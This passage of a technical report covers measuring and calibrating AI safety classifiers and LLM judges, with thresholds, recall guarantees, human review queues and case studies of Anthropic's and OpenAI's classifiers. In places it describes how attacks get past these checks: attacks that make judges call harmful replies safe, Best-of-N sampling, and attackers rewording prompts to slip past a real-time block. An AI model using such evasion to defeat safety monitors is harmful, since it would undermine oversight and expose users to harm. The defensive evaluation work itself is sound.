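Another approach is to estimate the judge's error rates separately for different kinds of content, as Lee and colleagues suggest for short and long replies. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a stratified method for judges whose performance varies across such groups. This method can correct for a known difference between groups, but each group needs its own expert labels.

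### How safety judges cope with attacks and changes of style

Tests suggest that safety judges' error rates can change a great deal. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes such as a different output style could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Deliberate attacks on the output made some judges classify every harmful reply as safe. In the running example, an unnoticed 24-point fall in recall would lower the corrected prevalence estimate from 0.10% to 0.07%.

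*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four specialised safety judges on replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of prompting, from plain harmful requests to automated attacks. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance.

Safety judges may do better on ordinary traffic than that result suggests. The researchers asked people to label only replies that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful. This removed the many plain refusals that any judge would get right and left a much harder set. Because of this filtering, the study also can't measure how much harm StrongREJECT missed. The four judges were small specialised models, so the result is weak evidence about the best general-purpose models of late 2026.

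The study is stronger evidence about false positives. By its counts, people found that only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 replies marked harmful were actually harmful. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless replies as harmful, it would mark about ten out of 10,000, so the attack would appear to work even on a model that produced only harmless replies. Misuse monitoring can produce the same false alarms if someone sends thousands of variants of a request.

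### When the judge and the classifier share blind spots

Even when a judge's overall error rates are measured accurately, its labels can give the wrong recall for a classifier if both tend to miss the same kinds of harm. In the running example, the classifier catches 900 harmful items and misses 100. Suppose the judge recognises 850 of the 900 but only 50 of the 100, so that its overall recall is 90%, as before. Even if experts remove all of the judge's false positives, the team will count 850 caught items and 50 misses, and estimate the classifier's recall at 94.4% instead of 90%. Dividing both counts by the judge's overall recall doesn't correct the estimate, because their ratio stays the same.

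The team needs to know the judge's recall on the classifier's misses, but these are so rare that finding about 100 in a random sample would take nearly a million expert labels. The team can more easily test the judge on misses already confirmed through user reports and red-teaming. They aren't a representative sample, but if the judge catches only half of them, its overall recall of 90% clearly doesn't apply to items the classifier passed. Pinterest keeps its judge separate from the models that enforce its policies, which reduces the risk of shared errors but doesn't eliminate it, since different models often make errors on the same content.

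Shared errors also distort comparisons between classifiers. Dorner and colleagues prove that if several classifiers are right on every item the judge gets right, scoring them against the judge's labels ranks them in reverse order of accuracy. Every additional item a better classifier gets right is one the judge got wrong, so it counts as a mistake. An operator whose classifier outperforms the judge therefore needs experts to label the items on which the two disagree.

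## Turning expert labels into calibrated scores and thresholds

Expert labels can measure how often a classifier is wrong, turn its raw scores into probabilities, and show where to set the threshold. Correcting the scores can take as few as a hundred labels, but guaranteeing high recall usually takes far more because it requires a random sample of harmful items.

### Measuring calibration error

To check a classifier's scores, a team sorts labelled items into score ranges, called bins. It then compares the average score in each bin with the share of items that experts found harmful. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

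ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average score in bin b − harmful share in bin b|.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 items, about half of them harmful.

| Score range | Items | Average score | Harmful share | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 400 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.044 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
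| 0.8–1 | 440 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.070 |

The ECE is 0.126. This classifier is overconfident, since its scores are closer to 0 and 1 than the harmful shares are. Studies of safety models often use a variant that compares the model's confidence in its verdict ("harmful" or "harmless") with how often that verdict is right.

ECE can make a classifier look either worse or better calibrated than it is. In a bin of 50 items with a true harmful share of 80%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 4.5 points, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier looks miscalibrated on a small sample. On live traffic, ECE can be low despite large errors. Suppose the 10,890 flagged items in the running example had an average score of 0.90. Only 8.3% of them are harmful, a gap of 82 points, but they are such a small share of the traffic that they would add only 0.009 to the ECE. A team should therefore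 check the gap in each bin, especially near and above the threshold.

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. Guard models are language models trained to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Most were overconfident, and the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.144 for prompts and 0.114 for replies. Calibration also varied with the source of the text. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 0.06 on replies from one chatbot and 0.39 on replies from another, though the samples were small (62 and 33 replies). Calibration is still a problem in newer guard models. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the lowest average ECE was 0.0875, and Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate classifiers, had less reliable confidence scores.

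### Three ways to correct scores

Temperature scaling fits a single number, T. It converts each score s to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), divides by T, and converts the result back to a probability. The team chooses the T that gives the correct verdicts the highest probability overall. With a T of 5, a score of 0.97 becomes 0.67 and a score of 0.03 becomes 0.33.

Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of items and leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it doesn't change any verdict made at a threshold of 0.5. An operator with a different threshold has to convert it along with the scores. With a temperature of 5, a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.57. If the operator left it at 0.80, the system would flag only items with raw scores above 0.999.

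Platt scaling fits two numbers:

corrected log-odds = a × raw log-odds + b.

The second number, b, shifts every score up or down, which helps if a classifier gives one verdict too often. The ranking stays the same as long as a is positive, but verdicts at a fixed threshold can change.

Isotonic regression fits a step function instead of a smooth curve. It can fit any relationship in which a higher score never means a lower probability, but with few labels it also fits random variation in the sample. If the eight highest-scoring items in a sample are all harmful, it assigns every future item in that range a probability of 100%, although the true share could be as low as 69%.

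*Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) tested isotonic regression and a smooth curve as ways to convert scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, into probabilities. The researchers sampled 1,000 tweets to British election candidates, 50 from each 0.05-wide score interval, and five people labelled each tweet. A Perspective score of 0.7 corresponded to only about a 20% chance that the majority would call the tweet toxic. The two methods gave similar results. On held-out tweets, correction reduced the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the label, from 0.25 to 0.06. Additional labels helped less as the total approached 1,000.

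Sampling evenly across scores is efficient because it collects more labels in the score ranges that are rare in live traffic. This doesn't bias the fitted curve if the team chooses tweets at random within each narrow score range. But the held-out tweets were also spread evenly across scores, so the Brier scores don't measure performance on ordinary traffic.

| Method | What it fits | Reasonable starting number of labels | Main weakness |
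|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | 100 | Can't correct a lean towards one verdict |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | A few hundred, with at least 50 from each class | Assumes a particular curve |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase | 1,000, spread across the scores | Overfits where labels are sparse |

These numbers are rough. The first comes from an experiment by Liu and colleagues, the middle one is a judgment, and the last comes from Vidgen and colleagues.

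Where the labels come from can matter more than how many there are. Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures for three guard models twice, once on 450 prompts from one benchmark and once on 100 items that resembled the test data. The smaller set worked better every time. For Llama Guard, expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts fell from 0.286 to 0.260 with the larger set and to 0.199 with the smaller one. On replies, the larger set made the other two models' calibration slightly worse. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports a bigger failure on multiple-choice questions, where a temperature fitted on different data raised one model's calibration error from 0.18 to 0.25.

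### How six language models did on Safety-Flag

Hu's benchmark, Safety-Flag, shows how much a corrected score can and can't fix. It draws about 200 items from each of seven sources:

- BeaverTails, which covers many kinds of harm in chatbot replies
- XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous
- Ethics, a set of everyday moral judgments
- WildGuard, which includes prompts designed to get past safeguards
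- Aegis, which uses a detailed list of safety categories
- ToxiChat, which covers offensive dialogue
- ToxiGen, which covers subtle hostility towards social groups

Hu tested six general-purpose models and calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two possible answers. For each model, Hu fitted a temperature on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. The last two columns show the error rate on all items and on the half with the highest confidence.

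| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Fitted T | ECE before and after | Errors, all items | Errors, confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 5.9 | 0.125 → 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 6.2 | 0.169 → 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 8.1 | 0.194 → 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 5.7 | 0.198 → 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
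| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 2.7 | 0.125 → 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 9.0 | 0.368 → 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Every model was overconfident. Temperature scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but Llama still flagged 85% of harmless items and OLMo still missed 54% of harmful ones. An operator could change those rates by moving the threshold, but the model's ranking of items limits how far.

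If people reviewed the half of the items each model was less confident about, Qwen2.5-32B would have a 4.4% error rate on the rest and OLMo would have 24.7%. OLMo is often wrong when it is most confident, and temperature scaling can't fix this because it doesn't change how the items rank by confidence.

These models are old and mostly small, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. A newer reference model, GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 19% of harmful ones. Hu also tested four dedicated guard models, which raised fewer false flags and had lower calibration errors than the general-purpose models on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

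Small changes to the prompt can invalidate a calibration. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the share of harmful items OLMo missed on Ethics fell from 80% to 2%, but the share of harmless items it flagged rose from 3% to 73%. An operator that uses a language model as a classifier should recheck its scores and threshold after any change to the prompt.

### Adjusting for rare harm

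Scores that are well calibrated on a balanced test set are far too high for live traffic, where harm is much rarer. The correction multiplies the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), by the change in the odds of prevalence:

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)],

where π is the harmful share of the test set and π′ is the live prevalence. On a balanced set, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the odds fall to 9 × 0.001/0.999, or about 0.009, so the probability of harm is about 0.9%. At a prevalence of 1%, it would be 8.3%.

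The formula assumes that the mix of harmful and harmless items changes but the distribution of scores within each class does not. Safety benchmarks often violate this assumption by including unusually difficult harmless items. If a harmless item in live traffic were one-tenth as likely to score around 0.9 as one in the test set, the probability of harm at that score would be 8.3% instead of 0.9%.

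The correction also magnifies small errors near the top of the scale. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a balanced-set score of 0.99 means a 9% chance of harm, but 0.999 means 50%. Few test sets are large enough to tell those two scores apart reliably. The formula gives a useful first estimate, but the team should then label random live items in the score ranges around the threshold and measure the share that is harmful.

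### Setting a threshold from the costs of mistakes

Once the scores are live probabilities, the costs of the two kinds of mistake determine the threshold. Suppose a miss costs c_M and a false flag costs c_F. Passing an item with probability p of being harmful has an expected cost of p × c_M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_F. Flagging is cheaper when

p > c_F / (c_F + c_M).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false flag, the operator should flag anything with more than a 9.1% chance of being harmful. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. When 0.1% of items are harmful, the 9.1% threshold corresponds to a score of 0.99 from a classifier calibrated on a balanced test set.

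If missing a harmful item is ten times as bad as a false flag, the classifier in the running example does more harm than good. Its 900 catches prevent harm equivalent to 9,000 false flags, but it produces 9,990 false flags. The operator should raise the threshold until the items just above it have a 9.1% chance of being harmful. The threshold should be set by the risk of these borderline items, because the average precision of all flagged items will be higher.

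The best model also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false flag. Hu calculates a model's overall loss as (1 − π)F + πλM, where F is the false-positive rate, M is the miss rate and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false flag. In the earlier comparison at a prevalence of 0.1%, Gemma caught 466 more harmful items per million than OLMo but wrongly flagged about 174,000 more harmless ones. If neither model's threshold changed, a miss would have to be about 373 times as bad as a false flag for Gemma to be the better choice.

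For each policy, the operator has to decide how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm, because no sample of labels can establish that. The answer depends on what happens to flagged items. Deleting a harmless post is worse than sending it to a reviewer, so a classifier may need a higher threshold for deletion than for review.

### Guaranteeing recall with 29 harmful items

An operator may instead need to promise a minimum recall. This requires a random sample of harmful items but no calibrated probabilities. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) describes a method that works with any classifier that produces scores.

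1. Draw n harmful items at random from all harmful traffic, excluding any items used to train the classifier.
2. Score them with the final version of the classifier.
3. Put the threshold just below the lowest score.

Recall would be below 90% only if none of the n items came from the lowest-scoring 10% of harmful traffic. The probability of this is 0.9ⁿ, which is 4.7% for 29 items. Twenty-nine items therefore guarantee at least 90% recall with 95% confidence. In general, to keep the miss rate below α with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the number of items must be at least

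n = ln δ / ln(1 − α).

A guarantee of 99% recall takes 299 items.

Choosing a threshold that catches 90% of the harmful items in a sample doesn't guarantee that it will catch 90% of harmful items in new data. When Tong and colleagues set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets, about half of the thresholds exceeded the target error rate.

At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 29 harmful items by uniform sampling takes about 29,000 labels, and finding 299 takes about 299,000. The operator can't save labels by taking the 29 items from the flagged queue, because all of them would score above the current threshold. Red-team items would guarantee recall only for attacks like those in the sample. Near-copies from one spam campaign don't count as separate items, because the method assumes independent items.

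The threshold from 29 items is also cautious. Its average recall would be 96.7%, so it would produce more false flags than a threshold with 90% recall. With 61 items, the operator could use the third-lowest score and keep the same guarantee, with an average recall of 95.2%. With 1,000 items, average recall would be about 91.5%.

Incorrect labels can make the threshold much too low. If an expert wrongly marks a harmless item with a score of 0.02 as harmful, that item could set the threshold by itself. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) shows that such mistakes usually preserve the miss-rate guarantee but increase false positives. In one of its examples, 15% of the items labelled as the more serious class really belong to the other class. A threshold that aims for a 5% miss rate has a true miss rate of only 0.6%, but its false-positive rate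 is about 70% instead of 36%.

A second expert should therefore recheck the lowest-scoring items, but must not discard a harmful item just because its score is unusual. If the experts miss subtly harmful items, the sample will lack them and the threshold may instead be too high.

### Conformal risk control and drift

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee with fewer harmful items. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove that a threshold keeps the average miss rate at or below α if

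(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where k is the number of sampled harmful items that the threshold misses. (This is their rule for an error that is either 0 or 1.) With 29 harmful items and a target of 10%, k can be 2, so the operator can use the third-lowest score. Just nine items are enough for an average recall of 90%, and 99 are enough for 99%.

"Average" here means the average over many repetitions of the whole process, each with a new sample. An operator who sets the threshold at the third-lowest of 29 scores still has about a 43% chance of getting less than 90% recall. A team that recalibrates many classifiers may accept a good average, but a team promising a minimum recall for one classifier should use the stricter method.

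Similar methods can limit false positives by using harmless items instead, which are plentiful in random traffic. To keep the false-positive rate in the running example below 0.09% with 95% confidence, an operator could set the threshold at the highest score among about 3,300 random harmless items. At that threshold, the classifier may catch far less than 90% of harmful items.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal thresholds on phishing and spam emails, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the emails only 11 different scores, so temperature scaling and isotonic regression flagged the same emails as the uncorrected threshold, with a false-positive rate of 4.0%. A conformal threshold based on 2,000 harmless emails reduced this to 0.8%, while recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, recall fell to 56%, which the researchers considered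 too low to use. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o produced finer scores and raised recall to 73%. Both models are outdated, but any classifier that gives only a few round-number scores has the same limitation.

All these guarantees assume that the sample and future traffic are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the items would be equally likely. In practice, future harmful items must come from the same mix as those in the sample. A rise in prevalence alone doesn't break a recall guarantee, because recall is measured only on harmful items. However, it makes the probabilities from the previous correction too low.

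New kinds of harm break a recall guarantee. Suppose a threshold gives 90% recall, and then harmful content in a new coded vocabulary grows to 20% of all harmful content. If the classifier catches 30% of the new material, overall recall falls to 78%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) points out that the guarantee includes no warning when this happens. The size of the drop is also hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied supply-chain predictions during the Covid-19 pandemic and found that the same shift reduced the coverage of conformal predictions by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others.

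### When policies and languages need separate thresholds

An overall guarantee can hide poor performance in one group. If 80% of harmful content is in English, a classifier with 95% recall in English and 70% across all other languages has 90% recall overall.

*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) found this pattern in software that checks surgical videos for a safe view of the anatomy. A threshold that limited the rate of wrong confirmations to about 10% overall allowed 17% to 21% on videos that experts disagreed about. Switching from an average guarantee to a high-probability one hardly helped, because the new guarantee still covered only the overall rate. Also controlling the rate on disputed videos solved the problem, but it reduced the share of safe views that one version confirmed in time from 33% to 11%.

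On Safety-Flag, Mistral-7B flagged 65% of harmless items and missed 4% of harmful ones under the Aegis policy, but flagged 22% and missed 38% under the BeaverTails policy. If both policies had the same target, a single threshold would be too low for Aegis or too high for BeaverTails. A single temperature may also leave scores poorly calibrated for some policies, since OLMo's expected calibration error (ECE) before correction was 0.04 on Aegis and 0.45 on BeaverTails.

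A single probability threshold for all languages minimises the total harm from mistakes if the scores are well calibrated in every language and the same mistake is equally harmful in each, even though recall may differ between languages. An operator that wants equal recall everywhere needs a separate threshold for each language. Policies also need their own thresholds when their mistakes differ in harm, since missing instructions for a weapon is worse than missing spam.

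Each recall guarantee requires its own set of harmful items. With 29 harmful items in each of the EU's 24 official languages, there could be a 69% chance that at least one language falls short of 90% recall. Guaranteeing 90% recall in all 24 languages with 95% confidence requires 59 harmful items per language, or 1,416 in total. If 0.1% of content is harmful, finding that many by uniform sampling would take about 1.4 million labels.

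One compromise is to fit Platt scaling with a single slope, a, shared by all languages and a separate shift, b, for each language. This needs fewer labels than fitting a separate slope for each language, because the shared slope is estimated from all the languages' labels. It can correct a classifier that scores one language consistently too high or too low, but it doesn't guarantee a particular recall in any language.

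## Sending uncertain items to human reviewers

A system with a single threshold decides every item automatically, even when the score gives little indication of whether the item is harmful. Adding a second threshold lets the system act on the highest scores, pass the lowest, and send everything in between to a review queue. Reviewers correct many of the classifier's mistakes, and their decisions also supply expert labels. But those labels provide no information about harmful items that score too low to reach the queue.

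### Two thresholds instead of one

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes fixed thresholds as typical practice on social platforms. Suppose the operator in the running example automatically removes the 500 highest-scoring flagged items and sends the other 10,390 to reviewers.

| | Items | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed automatically | 500 | 450 | 50 |
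| Sent to review | 10,390 | 450 | 9,940 |
| Passed | 989,110 | 100 | 989,010 |

If the reviewers make no mistakes, wrongful removals fall from 9,990 a day to 50. At one minute per item, reviewing the queue takes 173 hours a day, which requires about 43 people if each does four hours of sensitive review.

Where to put the thresholds depends on the cost of a review, c_R, as well as the costs of a miss (c_M) and a false flag (c_F). For an item with probability p of being harmful, review is the cheapest option when

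c_R / c_M < p < 1 − c_R / c_F.

If a miss counts as ten false flags and a review counts as a fifth of one, reviewers should see every item with a 2% to 80% chance of being harmful. With these weights, reviewing the queue in the table cuts the day's total loss from the equivalent of 10,990 false flags to 3,128, including 2,078 for the reviewers' time. If a review counted as more than 0.91 false flags, no item would be worth reviewing, and the operator would go back to a single threshold of 9.1%.

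The queue doesn't catch any of the 100 misses, because it contains only items the classifier would have flagged anyway. To catch more harm, the operator has to lower the bottom threshold. In the earlier sampling example, a second model ranked 60 of the 100 misses in the top 1% of passed items. Reviewing that 1% would raise recall to 96% but nearly double the queue, at 165 reviews for each miss found. The extra reviews are worthwhile if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false flag, but not if it is ten times as bad.

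### The risk–coverage curve

Coverage is the share of items that the system decides without a person, and risk is the error rate on those items. To draw a risk-coverage curve, a team ranks labelled items by the classifier's confidence and calculates the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on. If the classifier is right more often when it is more confident, risk falls as coverage falls. On Safety-Flag, halving coverage cut the best general-purpose model's error rate from 13.6% to 4.4%.

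A model can be well calibrated without its confidence helping to choose which verdicts to send to reviewers. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for correct and incorrect verdicts. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found a milder form of this problem in one model, Laya, which sometimes had a competitive Brier score for its confidence but still separated its correct verdicts from its mistakes poorly. Another model, Jev, was consistently more accurate when it was more confident.

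The curve can also mislead when harm is rare, just as accuracy can. In the running example, review reduces risk from 1.0% to 0.015% while coverage stays at 99%, but the system still misses one harmful item in ten. A team should therefore plot misses and false flags separately, or weight them by how serious each is.

### Predicting when a model is wrong

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, combine several signals to decide which of a language model's verdicts need review.

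1. The model answers with a single digit that means "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" or "the policy doesn't settle this".
2. A program records the probabilities of the possible digits, the model's stated confidence, and whether it chose one of the two inconclusive answers.
3. A small regression model, trained on items with known answers, turns these signals into a probability that the verdict is correct.
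4. If the probability is below a cut-off, the item goes to a person.

The researchers tested this on Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen models with two moderation datasets, and the combined signals gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than any existing uncertainty measure they tried. Asking the models to reason step by step made them overconfident, so the reported results leave out signals from the reasoning. The inconclusive answers also help decide where to send items. An item with too little evidence can go to a senior reviewer, while a gap in the policy needs a policy change, which reviewers can't make.

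The cost savings are less convincing than the design because the paper's formula overstates the benefit of escalation. It adds the full cost of each mistake that gets through and also subtracts that cost for each mistake a reviewer catches, so the benefit of catching a mistake is counted twice.

The double counting can change the conclusion. Suppose a model gets 150 of 1,000 items wrong, each mistake costs $1, and each review costs 64 cents, the ratio Bachar and colleagues used. Trusting every verdict costs $150. If the system escalates 200 items and 100 of them are mistakes, the reviews cost $128 and the remaining 50 mistakes cost $50, for a total of $178. The paper's formula gives $78. At these prices, escalation saves money only if more than 64% of escalated items are mistakes, but under the formula it appears to save money once more than 32% are.

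The price ratio is also specific to business losses, because Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of a mistake from the customers a company would lose. If a mistake means that someone gets help with a weapon, the harm may be a thousand times greater than the cost of a review, so even a small chance of error justifies a review.

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* warns that a model's confidence may be highest on the posts people disagree about most, such as satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language. A review queue made up of low-confidence posts would then leave out the cases that most need human judgment. The paper recommends testing any escalation signal against disagreement among annotators.

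*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) proposes one way to choose which posts to send to human reviewers. Several language-model agents judge a post from different perspectives, and the system compares their verdicts and their reasons. The comparison gives four patterns, such as agents reaching the same verdict for different reasons. These patterns identified contested posts better than measures of how much the agents disagreed, but only when the agents had different perspectives. Sampling several answers to the same prompt was not enough. The paper calls for tests on other datasets, languages and platform policies, followed by a trial with human reviewers to find out whether the method improves their decisions or saves them time.

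### When reviewers can't keep up

Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in mid-2023, according to figures that Lykouris and Weng cite. That is 4 million posts per reviewer per month, so the length of the queue matters as much as the quality of the scores. If 10,390 items enter the running example's queue each day and reviewers can handle 10,000, the backlog grows by 390 a day. After 26 days, new items wait more than a day for review, and people continue to see any harmful ones that stay up while they wait.

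Fixed thresholds make this worse because they don't adjust to the backlog. They send reviewers too many items on busy days, and on quiet days reviewers run out of work while the system makes mistakes on items just outside the band.

Lykouris and Weng propose an admission rule that takes the queue into account. The system makes a provisional decision on every post as it arrives, and a later review can reverse it. For each type of post, the rule calculates the expected loss per day from the better automatic decision:

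r = min(expected harm from keeping the post, expected benefit lost by removing it).

The total loss that a review could prevent is r times the number of days people will view the post. The system admits the post to the review queue if this loss, times a weight, is greater than the number of similar posts already waiting.

A post can be worth reviewing even if the best automatic decision seems clear. Suppose half of all type A posts do 1 unit of harm a day and the other half do 1 unit of good. For type B, one post in ten does 20 units of harm a day and the others do 1 unit of good. Type A does no net harm on average, so keeping and removing these posts are equally good choices. Type B does 1.1 units of net harm on average, so a rule based on averages might remove it automatically. But this would take down nine harmless posts for each harmful one, a loss of 0.9 units per post per day, compared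 with 0.5 for type A. Reviewing type B is therefore more valuable. If both types stay visible for ten days and the weight is 10, the system admits type A posts to review while fewer than 50 such posts are waiting, and type B posts while fewer than 90 are.

When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how hard that type is to review. Lykouris and Weng prove that the system's average extra loss over an ideal policy with the same capacity limits grows at most with the square root of the longest time a post stays visible. If that time rises a hundredfold, this bound rises tenfold, while the extra loss from using only AI or only people can grow a hundredfold.

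In simulations, the rule also did much better than rules that ignored congestion. But the theory assumes that reviewers are always right and that the mix of harmful and harmless posts within each type never changes, and neither is true on a real platform. The case for adjusting admissions to the backlog doesn't depend on the exact bound, though. A simple way for an operator to start is to narrow the review band when waiting times rise.

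### Anthropic's self-assessment

Anthropic uses its language model Claude to rank conversations for human review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation right after replying. Following a short added instruction, Claude states whether the user may have made a harmful request, the kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should look. The conversation is already in the model's memory cache, so the assessment needs little extra computing.

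With the false-positive rate held at 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between two models, not recall of actual harm. If the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and self-assessment catches none of the others, self-assessment's true recall is 62%. But some of its apparent false positives may be harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. Since June, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods did not, so at least some of its extra flags are valuable. Measuring either effect would require expert labels on a random sample of conversations.

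A 1% false-positive rate would also overwhelm reviewers who read conversations one by one. If 1,000 of a million daily conversations were harmful, self-assessment would flag about 780 of them along with 9,990 harmless ones. The Chinese news report *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (凤凰网, 2026) says that Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and sends its safety team the accounts with several high-risk flags in a day.

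Grouping flags by account can make a noisy signal much more reliable. Suppose staff review any account with at least three flags. If false flags are independent, an innocent account with 20 conversations has only a 0.1% chance of reaching three, while an account with ten harmful conversations is almost certain to. But false flags are seldom independent. A crime novelist, for example, may trigger one every day. False flags also accumulate with use, so an organisation with 10,000 harmless conversations would collect about 100. Staff therefore need to consider the amount and kind of use when they interpret a flag count. Grouping also doesn't help catch someone who needs only one harmful answer.

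Anthropic reviews these flags afterwards instead of using them to block replies. 凤凰网 reports that when the company tested self-assessment as a real-time block, the success rate of attacks fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could learn which messages triggered it and reword them. Delayed review doesn't give attackers this feedback, but it happens after the harmful reply has been sent.

### OpenAI's image classifier

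In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that helps organisations find previously unidentified child sexual abuse images. It is free for organisations that can review flagged images and report them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes Coop, a review tool that works with the classifier.

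Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI evaluated its new classifier on images uploaded by users and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Images flagged by the new classifier would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse. For example, if the old tool flagged 10,000 images and 1,000 were abusive, the new one would flag 5,200, and precision would rise from 10% to about 19%. Reviewers would save almost half their time but still see the same amount of abuse. The comparison doesn't measure how many abusive images both tools miss.

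Three early partners reported their own results, but each measured something different. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material, a measure of precision. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which also depends on the company's banning rules. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, a measure of recall for that kind of content.

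OpenAI's (2026) model card, which describes how the company built and tested the classifier, explains why precision on a held-out test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, as ROOST notes. Each organisation therefore has to measure precision on its own uploads before deciding how many reviewers it needs. The classifier also does worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

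The card also shows a large gap in recall between racial groups. According to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups. The miss rate for images tagged as Black is therefore 2.5 to 4 times as high. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap and say it should investigate the causes and show improvement. They expect other companies' classifiers to have similar biases, but those companies don't publish the figures.

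An organisation could not discover this gap from its review queue. Suppose there are 1,000 abusive images of children tagged as Black and 1,000 of children from a group with 87% recall. Reviewers would see 613 of the first set and 870 of the second, and might conclude that 41% of the abuse involved Black children when the true share was half. Precision might not reveal the gap either, because it could be identical for both groups. OpenAI was able to measure recall because NCMEC gave it access to images from past cases. The measured recall may still be too high, since someone had already found every image in those cases.

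### Why queue labels can't measure recall

A review queue contains only items that scored above the bottom threshold, so reviewers never see the harmful items that scored below it. Retraining on queue labels tends to preserve these errors. If the classifier gives low scores to harmful posts that use a new coded term, the posts pass, nobody labels them, and the next version has no examples to learn from.

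Even the precision estimate can be wrong if reviewers don't finish the queue. Suppose they handle the 8,000 riskiest of the running example's 10,390 items and find 430 of the 450 harmful ones. Precision among the reviewed items is 5.4%, but across the whole queue it is 4.3%. Labels from a random subset of the queue would give an unbiased estimate. The team also needs to label a random sample of automatic removals, because people don't otherwise check them.

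Adding a small random share of passed items to the queue lets a team estimate recall. Suppose reviewers also label 1,000 random passed items and 50 of the 500 automatic removals each day, which adds about 10% to their work. Over 91 days, they would find about nine misses. Each passed item had a 1 in 989 chance of selection, so those nine represent about 8,900 misses. The system caught about 81,900 harmful items in the same period, so estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 83% to 95%.

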